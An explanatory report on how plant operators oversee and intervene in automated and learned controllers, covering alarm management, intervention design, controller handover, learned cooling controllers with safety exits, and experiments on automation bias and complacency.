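*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium benefit for speed. It also found that people depended more on transparent automation, which is good only when the automation is reliable enough to justify it.

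In Pharmer and colleagues' own experiments, much depended on the kind of explanation. Participants steered a simulated ship away from a collision. An aid recommended a direction, and they had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose a manoeuvre. The ship needed to turn in 32 of the 40 scenarios, and the aid recommended the wrong direction in four of those, making it 87.5% reliable. Participants knew the aid was imperfect but not how often it failed.

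An earlier version of the aid had been right 87% of the time, but people had followed it only 71% of the time. To see what this can cost, suppose they had followed or rejected its advice at random, and that rejecting it always meant turning the other way:

0.71 × 0.87 + 0.29 × 0.13 = 0.66

People would have chosen the correct direction 66% of the time, compared with 87% if they had always followed the aid. In practice, they followed it 89% of the time when it recommended turning right to pass behind the other ship, as the collision rules they had learned required, but only 63% of the time when it recommended turning left.

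In the first new experiment, with 72 psychology students, the researchers added the collision rules to the aid's calculation and told participants which factors it considered. People followed the aid more and steered more safely than in the earlier study. The experiment doesn't show how much the explanation helped, because the aid had changed too. Some of the improvement may have come from advice that better fitted the rules people already wanted to follow.

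The second experiment was a cleaner test, in which half the participants saw an estimate of the aid's confidence next to each recommendation. The estimates brought no benefit. On harder problems the aid was less reliable, people trusted it less, and they followed its advice less often.

In both experiments, the trust people reported correlated fairly weakly with how often they followed the aid. Pharmer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens that found no significant correlation between how much individuals trusted automation and how much they depended on it. A plant therefore can't establish that a new display works by asking operators whether they trust the system.

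Decision speed is also an incomplete measure. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025), a review of research on drug production, reports that explanations significantly shortened decision times, raised trust, and made operators who understood the reasons more confident in following automated suggestions. These benefits matter because, according to the review, advanced process control can seem so unintuitive that operators switch it off. But an operator who quickly and confidently accepts a bad setpoint is worse off than one who hesitates. A useful trial on the dryer would mix sound and faulty recommendations and count how often operators accepted the sound ones and rejected the faulty ones.

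### What overseers ask for

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked twelve students and researchers in computer science and psychology, all with grading experience, to oversee an AI model's grading. Working in groups of three, the participants had twenty minutes to check the points the model had given to 82 exam answers, or less than fifteen seconds per answer. They then discussed what had gone wrong and designed better screens on paper.

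Most of the overseers had started by regrading every answer. They found this inefficient, and some felt bored or useless. The discussions led to four requirements: a clear understanding of their own role, insight into what the AI could do and how it decided, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other overseers and with the AI.

Some groups removed controls because they wanted a clear role. Two left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers because they were trying to stop deciding on each answer. One of the two also separated finding errors from correcting them. The dryer operator would face the same problem if she had to approve every new setpoint. She would have 96 approvals in an eight-hour shift and little attention left for the trend across the setpoints.

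Three of the four groups wanted to see how confident the AI was, even though confidence estimates had not helped in the ship experiment. These findings are compatible because the tasks differed. One workshop participant wanted to start with the answers the AI was least confident in, whereas the people steering ships had to decide whether to follow one recommendation. An operator with several units also has to choose where to look first, so a confidence estimate might help her. The workshops recorded what people wanted but did not test whether their screens improved performance.

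Two groups wanted the AI to have a friendly appearance, and one drew a penguin that danced or smiled at good answers. Faas and colleagues warn that human-like interaction can encourage bias and over-reliance. They also note that grading involved no direct time pressure and ask whether control over timing matters more in urgent tasks. It does on the dryer, where the load may scorch if the operator postpones a correction.

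### What alarms are for

Workers aren't always looking at a screen, so plants also need signals that interrupt them. *Alarm Management* (2021), a set of slides from the automation company ABB, compares two definitions of an alarm. The definition in IEC 62682, an international standard, covers malfunctions, deviations and abnormal conditions "requiring a timely response", a phrase that does not appear in the definition in EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of engineering equipment users. ABB advises against using alarms for normal events such as "pump stopped".

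The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), advises in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. In the overheating dryer, the operator needs three minutes to respond and the second gas valve needs four minutes to take effect. The air warms by 1 °C a minute and the load scorches at 186 °C, so the alarm has to sound at 179 °C or below. An alarm at 184 °C, though accurate, would leave only two minutes to prevent scorching.

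Plants used to have fewer alarms. Until the 1970s, according to ABB, each one took up control panel space and engineering time, so someone had to justify it. Engineers can now add an alarm in software with a click, and many alarms serve as general notifications.

The two documents limit how many alarms one operator should receive. ABB took these figures from earlier editions.

| Measure | IEC 62682 | EEMUA 191 |
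|---|---|---|
| Average in normal operation | 1 per ten minutes is acceptable | Fewer than 1 per ten minutes |
| First ten minutes of an upset | Fewer than 10 | Fewer than 10 |
| Alarms that stay active for a long time | Fewer than 5 | Fewer than 10 |

The average is based on how long an operator needs to deal with a problem. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineering body, says an operator takes about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. The Safety Centre's benchmarks are for large process plants with central control rooms, and it advises other plants to adjust them.

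An operator limited to one alarm every ten minutes can receive 144 a day. If she supervised five units, each with a detector that raised 29 false alarms a day, the false alarms alone would use up that allowance. Engineers who add AI monitoring to a plant therefore need to count all the alarms that reach one person, because each detector can look acceptable by itself.

In the newer edition of IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the alarm system is meant to support the operator's response as well as notify her. The newer edition of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) treats alerts, events and prompts separately from alarms. That separation is useful for an AI-run dryer. A notice that automatic control has resumed as planned should be visible, but it shouldn't sound like an alarm because it needs no corrective action.

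### Alarm floods and Milford Haven

An average alarm rate doesn't show how many alarms an operator faces in a crisis. The Safety Centre defines an alarm flood as more alarms than an operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The Safety Centre also observes that an alarm system is most useful during an upset, which is when most systems fail. An overwhelmed operator may ignore the alarms and look for the cause another way.

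Alarm overload was one of the problems at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, before the explosion and fires of 24 July 1994. Staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours, according to HSE. The official investigation counted 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm took ten minutes to handle, one operator would have needed almost two days to deal with them all.

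HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists failures that fewer alarms would not have fixed. The control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut. The control panel graphics did not give the necessary overview of the process, which made it harder for operators to understand how the readings fitted together. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would have given operators more time to notice that the valve indication was wrong, but they would still have needed a reliable measurement and a useful picture of the plant.

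Too many alarms can lead operators to ignore them long before an emergency. The oil and gas industry group HPOG describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people and injured eight on 25 September 1998. Operators there routinely ignored alarms, which came 300 to 400 times a day, two to three times the average in the guidance. During one incident there were 8,500 alarms, about twelve a minute.

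Engineers reduce the alarm load through alarm rationalisation, which means reviewing each alarm and recording why it exists. The Safety Centre suggests that a plant with only moderate problems can start with the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. It also recommends giving about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, because a high priority is of little use to an operator if half the alarms have it. Operators can shelve a nuisance alarm, which hides it temporarily. A time limit on shelving is important because a shelved alarm does not sound again until the software or the operator restores it.

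ABB reports that a gas processing plant in Egypt cut its alarms from 400 every ten minutes to 8, while shutdowns fell from 25 a year to 6. ABB led the work and compared the plant before and after it, so this is weak evidence that the alarms caused the shutdowns. It does show that a plant can make very large cuts in its alarm rate.

Reducing alarms can also remove information that operators use. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that following EEMUA 191 may mean cutting alarms to a tenth of their current number, and that organisations struggle to do this without reducing operators' situation awareness. Suppose the dryer operator has learned that a minor burner alarm, which needs no action, usually comes shortly before the air temperature drifts. If engineers delete it, she loses an early clue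 that no procedure mentions. They could move the burner reading to her trend display, but they would first have to ask her how she uses the alarm.

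## In what ways can a worker intervene, and what makes an intervention succeed?

After noticing and understanding an alarm, an operator still has to choose a response. On the hypothetical dryer, her options range from ignoring a suggestion to stopping the whole machine, and the stronger interventions are not always safer.

### From refusing advice to stopping the machine

The mildest intervention is to reject a recommendation, which is possible only where the software recommends actions and a person carries them out. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a plant operator whose software warns that a pump needs replacing. She does not replace it, but keeps a spare ready and waits to see whether the prediction comes true. New systems of this kind often raise false alarms, so a plant that obeyed every warning would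 make many needless repairs. Rejecting a recommendation leaves the process as it was, so it helps only if the process was already running well.

An operator can also temporarily change a setpoint or limit to correct something she knows better than the software, and leave the rest of the work to it. For example, if a load of granules has a delicate coating, she can cap the dryer's air at 160 °C until the load is through, while the learned controller continues to choose temperatures below the cap.

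Pausing a robot arm stops it, but pausing the dryer's learned controller leaves the dryer running at the last setpoints. Air at 168 °C keeps blowing over granules that may already be too dry. Pausing the controller therefore gives the operator time to think only while conditions are steady.

Under manual control, the operator sets the dryer's air temperature and feed rate herself. This gives her the most influence over the dryer while it is running, but takes most of her attention away from her other units.

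A normal stop shuts the dryer down in stages. The feed stops, the granules still inside take twenty minutes to reach the outlet, then the burner goes out and the fan cools the empty machine. An emergency stop halts the hazardous process as fast as is safe, even if that ruins the product, and someone has to reset it before the dryer can restart.

### Why stopping can be a hazard

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop.

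| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the actuators goes off at once | A saw blade coasts or brakes to rest |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled halt, then power goes off | A robot arm brakes along its path, then its motors lose power |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled halt and power stays on | A robot arm holds its position, ready to continue |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, and designers choose between them by assessing the risks. A category 2 stop suits a pause, because the machine can carry on without a restart. But the motors still have power, so anyone nearby depends on the control system to keep the machine still.

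A category 0 stop would be a poor choice for the dryer as a whole. The dryer takes in 3 tonnes of granules an hour and each granule spends twenty minutes inside, so it holds one tonne at a time. If the burner, feed screw and fan all lose power together, that tonne lies against hot metal with no moving air to carry the heat away, and it may scorch or start to smoulder. A controlled stop over twenty minutes would avoid this, but the feed screw has to stop immediately if it has caught somebody's sleeve.

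Designers can deal with this conflict by having the emergency stop cut power to the screw and the burner at once but leave the fan running. Similar conflicts arise in other continuous processes. A chemical reactor that produces its own heat may depend on its stirrer and cooling water, so switching everything off would remove what keeps the reaction under control.

Stopping also makes work for the operator. The dryer's scope statement excludes restarts with granules inside, so after an emergency stop she has to clear the machine and start it without the learned controller. Herrmann observes that people tend to let the process run rather than use the emergency stop, because the interruption is costly and the restart slow. Delaying a stop can do far more harm than losing a load, as at the Milford Haven refinery, where staff tried to keep running a unit that they should have shut down. Operators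 are more likely to make this mistake when a plant gives them no option between full automation and an emergency stop.

### Interventions that end by themselves

In *Intervention User Interfaces*, Schmidt and Herrmann (2017) describe a kind of interface for systems that normally run without user input. They define an intervention as a user's action that diverts an automated system from its predefined behaviour while it is in use. The interface should keep people aware of the process without demanding much attention, suggest what they could do, and let them change the running process with immediate effect.

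Parking a car is an example of how intervention works. A driver who parks without assistance judges and corrects the car's movement every 100 to 500 milliseconds. With a parking assistant, she only picks a space and starts the procedure. When she intervenes, she returns to fine control for as long as she needs it.

Returning the system to automatic operation is the difficult part. Some truck drivers switch off the system that brakes for vehicles ahead and then forget to switch it back on. Schmidt and Herrmann say this regularly causes accidents, and they blame a design that offers only on and off. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the braking assistant for a preset time, after which the assistant switches itself back on and signals that it has done so.

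An intervention is temporary, which distinguishes it from the other things a dissatisfied operator might do. The system stays active in the background during an intervention, ready to resume, whereas an emergency stop shuts it down until somebody restarts it. A reconfiguration changes the system permanently, and a plant should consider one when operators keep making the same intervention.

A workaround is a deliberate way of getting a task done that nobody planned, expected or allowed. It usually departs from the procedures around the technical system and leaves the system itself unchanged. On the dryer, an operator who cannot make the controller keep her setpoint might enter the product code of a more delicate material so that it runs cooler. The granules come out fine, but the batch record is false, and the night shift cannot tell that the dryer is running on the wrong code. A visible cap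 on the air temperature would have had the same effect on the granules without misleading anyone.

### Six levels of effort

Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they demand, especially for planning. He gives one version for continuous control and another for decisions on single cases, such as a warehouse order. The table applies the continuous version to the dryer.

| Level | What the user does | On the dryer (invented) |
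|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the automation until a set time or until the situation changes | Holds the present setpoints for ten minutes while a colleague cleans a sensor |
| 2 | Takes over detailed control for a while | Sets temperature and feed rate herself until a wet load has passed |
| 3 | Temporarily changes data, thresholds or rules | Caps the air at 160 °C for one delicate load |
| 4 | Makes such a change to find out what it does | Raises the moisture target from 8.0 to 8.3% for an hour to see whether gas use falls |
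| 5 | Makes a change for a period in the future | Lowers the maximum feed rate for tomorrow night, when a wet delivery is due |
| 6 | Influences several processes and watches for side effects | Slows the dryer to relieve the packing line while checking that the silo upstream does not overflow |

A stronger intervention doesn't necessarily require more thought from the operator. An emergency stop has drastic consequences but takes hardly any thought. Capping the air temperature is a gentler intervention, but the operator has to anticipate what the controller will do under the cap. A hurried operator will probably choose whatever takes the least thought, so the easiest actions also need to be safe.

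Herrmann's order of the levels may not hold in a factory, because the effort of an intervention depends on practice as well as planning. Herrmann places detailed control at level 2 because people can rely on existing plans and unconscious routines. That is plausible for a driver who takes the wheel, since she has probably driven by hand that week. But an operator who last ran the dryer manually three years ago has no such routine, and she may find the level 3 cap much easier.

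Herrmann states that he derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, not from his own empirical research. He knows of no complete, systematically designed intervention interface, only single features such as the party button on a heating system, which keeps a house warm for one evening. Interventions are also difficult to study in a laboratory, because they respond to rare problems that experimenters can't anticipate or reproduce systematically. The taxonomy is a useful checklist for a designer, but there is no evidence yet that an interface with all six levels works better than one with two.

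### What the interface needs

The design requirements have a similar basis. Schmidt and Herrmann adapted established rules for ordinary user interfaces, and Herrmann extended the adapted rules. Several of his requirements address failures already seen in the dryer example.

The operator needs to be able to find out whether an intervention is advisable and what effects it might have. Everyone the intervention affects, including colleagues who did not start it, needs to see when it begins and ends and who is in control during it. If the operator caps the temperature at 13:50 and goes off shift at 14:00, her successor needs to see the cap, the reason for it and when it expires. Herrmann also wants the system to record each intervention, ideally with the employee's comment on why she made it.

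The controls should be as quick to reach as an emergency stop, and the user should be able to end an intervention quickly and undo its effects. A dryer operator can withdraw a setpoint but can't restore scorched granules. Schmidt and Herrmann accept that reversing an action itself may be impossible and suggest reversing its impact where possible. Granules that are too damp can go through the dryer again, so an operator who is unsure should generally err towards damp.

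Herrmann also asks that users be able to correct sensing, deciding and acting separately, so that they intervene no more than necessary. For example, when the crusted outlet sensor is stuck at 8%, an operator who can only switch to manual has to do all the controller's work because of one bad reading. If the software lets her replace that reading with a laboratory value for the next hour, she can leave the controller running and repeat the laboratory test before the hour is up.

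Schmidt and Herrmann want the interface to demand as little attention as possible, yet also to show what the automation is doing and when a person could intervene. They call this tension the feedback dilemma. They propose giving little feedback in regular use and detailed feedback during an intervention, but the operator must still notice in time that an intervention is needed. In *From Interaction to Intervention*, Herrmann, Schmidt and Degeling identify this as a challenge that calls for timely alarms.

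They also suggest rules that make a risky intervention harder to begin than to end. For the truck brakes, the system could require two people to start a deactivation but let either of them end it. The same rule might work for suspending an alarm on the dryer, but it would be a bad rule for taking manual control, because at night there may be only one person in the control room.

### Switching controllers without a jump

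Changing who controls a process can itself disturb the process. Suppose an ordinary controller with proportional and integral parts runs the dryer's gas valve. It calculates:

valve opening = K × gap + I

The first term is the proportional correction, with K still at 2 percentage points per degree, and I is a running total that grows while the air is below its setpoint. In this example, it grows by half a percentage point per minute for each degree below the setpoint.

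The operator switches the valve to manual and holds it at 40% for twenty minutes, while the air stays 10 °C below its setpoint. If the controller keeps calculating during this time, its integral term, I, grows by 0.5 × 10 × 20 = 100 points, although the valve doesn't respond. When she switches back to automatic, the formula gives at least 20 + 100 = 120%, so the valve jumps from 40% to fully open. The air then overshoots its setpoint. If it stayed 10 °C above, the controller would need another twenty minutes to remove those 100 points.

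Engineers call this integrator windup. It can also happen in automatic mode, whenever a valve is already fully open and the gap persists. The remedy for manual control is to keep recalculating I so that the formula always gives the valve's actual position:

I = 40 − 2 × 10 = 20

When she switches back, the controller starts from 20 + 20 = 40%, where she left the valve, and then opens it gradually, by 5 points a minute at first. This is called bumpless transfer. It has to work in the other direction too, so that manual control begins at the valve's current position, not the position she last set by hand.

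If an operator has been holding a dryer's air at 150 °C and the learned controller chooses 172 °C, the setpoint will jump by 22 degrees when she hands back control, unless other software limits how fast it can change. Engineers can't prevent the jump by recalculating one running total inside the controller's neural network.

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes such a limit for a learned controller of chilled-water valves in hotels. In each five-minute cycle, the controller can move a valve by at most 10 percentage points from the last command the equipment carried out, whoever issued it. If an operator has moved a valve to 30% and the model's last proposal was 80%, the controller's next command can be no higher than 40%. If the limit were counted from the proposal instead, the next command could be no lower than 70%, a jump of at least 40 points.

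The limit should not apply to the operator or the safety system. At 10 percentage points every five minutes, closing a fully open valve takes fifty minutes, which would be too slow for an overheating dryer.

### Fallback controllers and the way back

With a fallback controller, an operator who distrusts the learned controller can switch it off without having to run the process by hand. For the dryer, the fallback could keep the feed slow and constant and set the air temperature from a four-row table, with one fixed temperature for each range of feed moisture. It would waste some gas, but an engineer can check every row.

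The fallback could take over if the operator selects it, if the learned controller sends no new setpoint for six minutes, or if its setpoints repeatedly break a limit. Ali and colleagues use a set of rules as a fallback, and their software withdraws control from the learned controller when its measured violation rate reaches 60%. The learned controller can regain control after at least five hours if its predicted rate is below 40%, or if an operator promotes it. The gap between the two thresholds should keep control from switching repeatedly. A plant that can spoil a tonne of product in twenty minutes would need much stricter figures.

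A fallback is useful only if it does not share the fault that made it necessary. The four-row table uses the moisture of the incoming granules, so a crusted sensor at the outlet would not affect it. But if the gas valve is stuck, neither the table nor the learned controller can control the burner. Staff also have to test the fallback from time to time, because otherwise they may discover in an emergency that someone changed the burner and never updated the table.

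An intervention also needs a way to hand control back to the learned controller. A timer is the obvious method and works for the party button, but it is less suitable for safety functions, as *Intervention and EUD* (Herrmann, Lentzsch and Degeling) shows with a fall detector in an elderly person's home. The family switches the detector off while grandchildren jump around. It should come back on when the person is alone again, which may be in one hour or in five.

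Suppose the dryer operator takes over because a load has arrived with 42% moisture, well outside the tested range. If automatic control returns after thirty minutes and the wet granules are still coming in, it will again be running outside that range. Automatic control should return only after feed moisture has stayed below 35% for some minutes. The screen should announce the change a few minutes beforehand and let her postpone it.

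Some systems never switch back by themselves after a worker intervenes, and this can also be right, depending on which state is safer to leave unattended. In truck braking, the automation is the protection, so forgetting to restore it is dangerous. A plant that has switched from a learned controller to a well-tested fallback can wait for a person to decide when to switch back, because forgetting to do so just wastes some energy.

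### Google's cooling systems

From 2016, operators at Google's data centres received cooling recommendations from an AI system and carried them out by hand. On paper, they had firm control because they could reject any recommendation. However, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found that this took too much effort and supervision. Google then let the software control the cooling directly.

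The later system worked in five-minute cycles. It discarded low-confidence actions, and both the AI software and the local control system checked the rest against safety limits. Operators could exit AI control at any time, and control then passed smoothly to the older rules to prevent sudden changes. The company itself reported average energy savings of about 30%. Critics later faulted a 2016 claim of a 40% cut in Google's cooling energy for its lack of peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

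*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives much more detail about a related system, which Luo, Paduraru and colleagues tested in two buildings with Trane, a supplier of building controls. One was a university, and the other combined shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, the software chose twelve settings for the plant that chills water for cooling, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps.

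It had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. The software could guarantee the first kind, such as a maximum setpoint, simply by never choosing anything higher. It could only predict whether a measured water temperature would stay under its limit. Ten neural networks made each prediction, and the software rejected an action unless

average prediction + spread of the predictions ≤ limit

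Suppose the limit is 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.2 °F. If the standard deviation among the networks is 0.5 °F, the average plus the standard deviation is 44.7 °F and the software allows the action. If the standard deviation is 1 °F, the total is 45.2 °F and the software discards the action. The software therefore stays further from the limit when the networks disagree more.

Writing the constraints down was hard because the facility managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable but had never had to list every rule in advance. Some constraints conflicted and left no permitted action. Others were so tight that the existing rule-based controller also broke them.

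The rule-based controller ran the plant by default, and the learned controller took over only after an operator on the building's side flipped a switch. Control returned to the rule-based controller automatically if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action. Either Trane or the research team could also switch off the learned controller if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before AI control could resume.

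The two controllers alternated daily for three months at each site. The learned controller used about 9% less energy than the rule-based one at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept to the constraints about as well. Trane had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, so savings at an average plant might be larger. But the tests ran in the season between cool and warm weather, and the savings were smaller when it was hot and demand was high. The researchers excluded the first two hours after every switch because the previous controller's decisions could still affect the results. Earlier decisions can also affect a process after an operator takes it over, so she should not judge her own settings by the first readings.

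The tests also included a case where a well-meant intervention could have been a mistake. A sensor inside one chiller read 2 °F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The software learned to allow for the difference and set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave 45 °F at the pipe. A worker who saw only the setpoint would have had good reason to override it. To judge it correctly, the worker would have needed to see both sensors and know that their readings differed.

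Luo and colleagues do not report how often anyone used the exits or whether people used them at the right moments. Their tests are evidence that a learned controller can save energy with well-designed exits in place, but energy data can't show whether operators recognise when to use an exit.

Results since then have varied. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14 to 21% in a working data centre. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) cites a tropical facility where learned control saved only 5.5% at part load and 3% at full load. Safety has become a main research concern. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a controller that first learned by imitation, with software that corrected its chosen actions. It broke temperature limits far less often than a controller whose only safeguard was penalties during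 training, and it still saved substantial power.

*Reinforcement Learning for Model-Free Control of a Cooling Network* notes that industrial use of reinforcement learning remains less common than research in simulations and games. Ali and colleagues, for example, took a cautious approach with their hotel controller. It makes proposals for 104 units in shadow mode, so it runs on live data but no equipment carries out its decisions. They do not claim that it has produced savings or improved comfort in a real building. Process plants have sometimes moved faster, as ENEOS Materials did with its distillation column.

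### A ten-minute budget

An intervention can have an excellent interface and a smooth handover and still come too late. Suppose the dryer is running a grade of granules that can withstand 200 °C for a short time. The operator's aim is to prevent the safety system from tripping at that temperature and leaving her with a hot load to clear. A fault makes the air heat up by 1.5 °C a minute, and the alarm sounds at 185 °C. The time available is:

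(200 − 185) / 1.5 = 10 minutes

She takes two minutes to notice the alarm, because she is busy with another unit. Finding the cause takes four minutes and acting on it takes one. The air keeps warming for three more minutes before her action takes effect:

2 + 4 + 1 + 3 = 10 minutes

By these times, she acts just soon enough to keep the safety system from tripping. But if the times are averages, and she is slower than average as often as she is faster, the system will trip in about half of such upsets.

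To find out how much spare time she needs, suppose the time she takes to notice the problem has a standard deviation of one minute, the time to diagnose it two minutes, and the time for each of the other two steps half a minute. If these times vary independently, their total has a standard deviation of √(1 + 4 + 0.25 + 0.25), or about 2.3 minutes. If the total follows a bell-shaped distribution, she needs 1.645 standard deviations of spare time, or 3.9 minutes, to succeed 95% of the time. The alarm would have to sound 13.9 minutes before the trip, at about 179 °C. But the learned controller may choose air temperatures up to 180 °C, so that alarm would also sound when nothing was wrong.

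An alarm that sounds when the air temperature is, for example, 8 °C above its setpoint would help in many cases. If the air started at 160 °C, the operator would get the alarm at 168 °C, more than 21 minutes before the trip. If the air started at 180 °C, she would get it at 188 °C with only eight minutes left, so the plant would have to keep the fixed alarm as well.

Diagnosis is the longest and most variable step, so the biggest improvement comes from letting the worker act before she finishes it. She could shut off the gas, which removes the source of heat whatever the fault is, and leave the fan and feed screw running. Noticing the problem, acting and waiting for the effect then take six minutes on average, and about eight minutes is enough in 95% of cases. Some granules will come out damp and need to be dried again, but she can look for the fault while the dryer cools.

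This only works for faults that develop slowly enough. If the air heats up by 3 °C a minute, the alarm comes five minutes before the trip, but her quickest response takes six minutes. For a fault that fast, the plant needs a fallback or a safety system that acts without her.

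## How reliably do people catch the failures of automation they supervise?

The ten-minute budget for the overheating dryer was based on the operator getting an alarm and responding correctly. If the learned controller chooses a bad setpoint, there may be no alarm, because every sensor is working and every value is within its limits. Saving the load then depends on a person doubting the setpoint. Psychologists have tested how often people catch such failures, mostly in experiments with students using simulated equipment.

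### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants. Bainbridge argues that designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can, leaving operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Operators also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

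Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. An expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner, and will then find it hard to tell whether a swinging temperature comes from a fault or from her own corrections.

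Taking over from automation also requires knowledge. People learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they can recall what they learned quickly only if they use it often. They also need to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Operators who take over from automation in an emergency don't have time to do this.

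Operators have to take over in difficult situations. If the automation can't cope, something unusual has probably happened, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

Bainbridge argues that people can't reliably watch automation. She cites research on vigilance in which even highly motivated people could effectively watch a display for only about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm system therefore has to do the watching, and somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Operators also can't check each decision as it happens, because the plant installed the automation to decide better or faster than they can. They can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.

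Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

She also warns that good control can hide a fault. Suppose soot slowly blocks the burner of the invented dryer. The controller opens the gas valve a little wider each day to keep the air at 160 °C. The temperature trend looks normal until the valve is fully open. Then the air cools, and no one can increase the gas flow any further. An operator or alarm tracking the valve position would have caught the fault weeks earlier.

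Bainbridge's argument depends on the plant needing a person to take over. She accepts that a plant should shut down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. The dryer does not clearly meet that condition, because stopping it leaves a tonne of hot granules inside. Her short paper relies mostly on other people's studies for its premises that operators' skills fade and that they are poor at staying vigilant. How large these effects are in a modern plant is a separate question.

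### Complacency, automation bias and skill loss

Researchers now use separate names for the problems Bainbridge described. Complacency means checking an automated function too little because one assumes it works. Automation bias means relying on a computer's advice instead of looking thoroughly at the other information. A person who follows wrong advice as a result makes a commission error. Skill loss is a decline in the ability to do the automated task by hand.

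An operator who accepts a computer's diagnosis without opening any readings shows both complacency and automation bias. The cause of a particular failure still matters, because better access to the readings may help an operator who didn't look at them but won't help one who looked and believed the computer anyway.

### Monitoring alongside other work

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software looked for system malfunctions and missed some of them. The software's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about twenty minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching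 the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability changed.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on an experiment with 24 adults. Its design is so similar to that of the 1993 work that the two publications should probably count as one piece of evidence. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. Highly reliable software caught fourteen and left two to the person, while less reliable software caught nine and left seven. The person had ten seconds to respond to each.

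After the fourth ten-minute block, people whose software varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while people whose software had constant reliability continued to catch few. Whether that constant reliability was high or low made no significant difference. The researchers had expected unchanging software behaviour to cause complacency, but the result still surprised them. When they switched the software off for the last twenty minutes, the group used to constant reliability improved but did not catch up with the other group.

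The experiments support the idea that other work makes people worse at monitoring, which is a concern for a dryer operator who also looks after several other units. They are weaker evidence about vigilance over a quiet night, because even with the better software, participants had a failure to catch every five minutes on average, whereas a good controller on a dryer might fail once a month.

### Following a wrong diagnosis

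*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a task closer to running a process plant. Participants supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, which kept oxygen, pressure, temperature and other values in range. When a valve stuck or a sensor failed, an alarm went off, and participants had to identify the fault and order the right repair. They also had to keep the system stable during the repair, which took a minute.

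The first experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group worked without a computer aid throughout. The other three groups had the aid during the middle three of five 40-minute blocks. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. The researchers had told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses.

| Help from the aid | Correct diagnoses while the aid was right | Wrong on the final fault |
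|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis | About 100% | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | About 100% | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and actions, carried out once the student confirmed | About 100% | 5 of 14 |

Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis. That number differed by only one or two students between the three kinds of aid, so the experiment can't show which kind is safest in this respect. Manzey and colleagues also cite two earlier studies of a similar task in which 21% and 75% of participants made this error, so a single percentage for how often people follow bad advice would be misleading.

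Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. These 11 spent no longer than usual on each reading, while the students who caught the error had slowed down when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis.

In a second experiment, with 88 engineering students, the researchers stopped the simulation straight after the aid's wrong diagnosis and asked participants what they had seen. Eleven had followed the diagnosis. Six of them had not checked all the readings, and one had checked them all, remembered that they contradicted the diagnosis, and followed it anyway. The other four had opened all the readings but couldn't recall them correctly. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the diagnosis implied, although the screen had shown a much lower value.

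Decades earlier, Bainbridge had similarly observed that when plants have operators log readings to keep them attentive, the operators can write numbers down without noticing what they are. A checkbox labelled "I have verified the setpoint" is likely to have the same weakness.

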